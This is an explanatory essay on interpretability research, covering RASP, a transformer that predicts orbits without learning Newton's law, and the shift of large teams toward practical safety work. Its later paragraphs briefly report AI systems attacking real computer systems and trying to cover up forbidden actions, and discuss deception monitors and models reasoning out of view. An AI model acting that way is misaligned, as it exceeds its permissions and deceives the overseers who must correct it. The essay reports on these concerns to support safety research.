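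Some researchers try to predict which rules a transformer will learn in a form that works for inputs of any length. One tool they use is RASP, a small programming language from 2021 whose operations resemble attention. "Select" picks out positions, and "aggregate" combines the values there. Eberle and colleagues explain that nesting these operations is enough to reverse or sort a sequence. In 2024, Hattie Zhou and others conjectured that transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs when a short program in a version of RASP solves the task at every length.

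If no symbol in a list occurs twice, a model can copy the list with an induction head, and the same short rule works for ten symbols or a thousand. If symbols repeat, the last one written may match several places in the list, so the model needs another way to keep track of its position.

The conjecture describes what models tend to learn in training, which a particular model may not have learned. Eberle and colleagues also point out that RASP describes what transformers could do in minimal settings, and that researchers cannot yet use it to understand real-world models.

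### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A model may also predict well on new examples of a familiar task without having learned the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the paths of planets, and it accurately predicted orbits it had not seen. They then tested whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics.

In Newton's account, the next position of a planet depends on its last two positions and its acceleration:

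next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Gravity accelerates a planet towards the sun, and this acceleration weakens with the square of the distance. But a model could make the same predictions without computing any forces, by fitting an ellipse to the positions so far and continuing along it. That method is closer to Kepler's earlier description of the planets.

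Vafa and colleagues examined the model's inductive bias, or how it tends to generalize when it learns something new from limited data. If the model had organized its knowledge around Newton's quantities, it should generalize from them. They fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, but its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravitation, which changed depending on the part of the data they tested. They conclude that the model had learned piecemeal heuristics.

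This is good evidence that accurate predictions do not require Newton's law, but weaker evidence that the model had no general procedure for orbits. A model could predict orbits by fitting ellipses, without representing forces, and might then learn forces badly in fine-tuning. The test measures what a model can easily learn next, which may differ from how it makes its original predictions. To find out whether the model fitted ellipses, researchers would have to look for the parameters of an ellipse in its activations and test whether changing them changes its predictions.

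More data does not seem to be enough. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that forces failed to emerge even in a transformer the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens. The paper looks for an explanation in the inductive biases that guide what a transformer learns.

### Whether to aim for a complete account

It is unclear how much of a large model anyone could explain to this standard, but Eberle and colleagues argue that the field should try much harder to find the algorithms. They say research has concentrated on making models larger, while studies of how models work remain fragmented. They propose a growing library that records basic operations, simple tasks that require each one, and the mechanisms that carry them out. Researchers would then study how models combine the operations, and use ablations to check each operation's role. They hope this would lead to better understanding,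 more efficient training and better designs.

Two of the largest interpretability teams have instead shifted towards practical safety work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe turning from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year it shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also studies models at other levels of description.

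Lindsey's reasons are largely about urgency. Models increasingly solve tasks without writing out their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Reading a model's written reasoning may therefore catch fewer problems. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. These are reasons to put other work first, but they do not imply that full reverse engineering is impossible.

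Cammarata is more hopeful about studying networks directly. If most neurons are already understandable, researchers can skip untangling them, and AI agents can run far more experiments than people could. That would make a complete account easier to produce, but agents would still need the controls described above. An agent that tries thousands of mappings or circuits is also more likely to find one that fits by accident.

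How complete an explanation has to be depends on its use. A monitor for hidden deception can be valuable if its signal is reliable in the situations where the model operates, even if nobody knows how the model computes that signal. Ruling out deception in untested situations is much harder, because it would require knowing which parts of the model could produce deception and what would activate them. A collection of well-explained examples is not enough to establish that.
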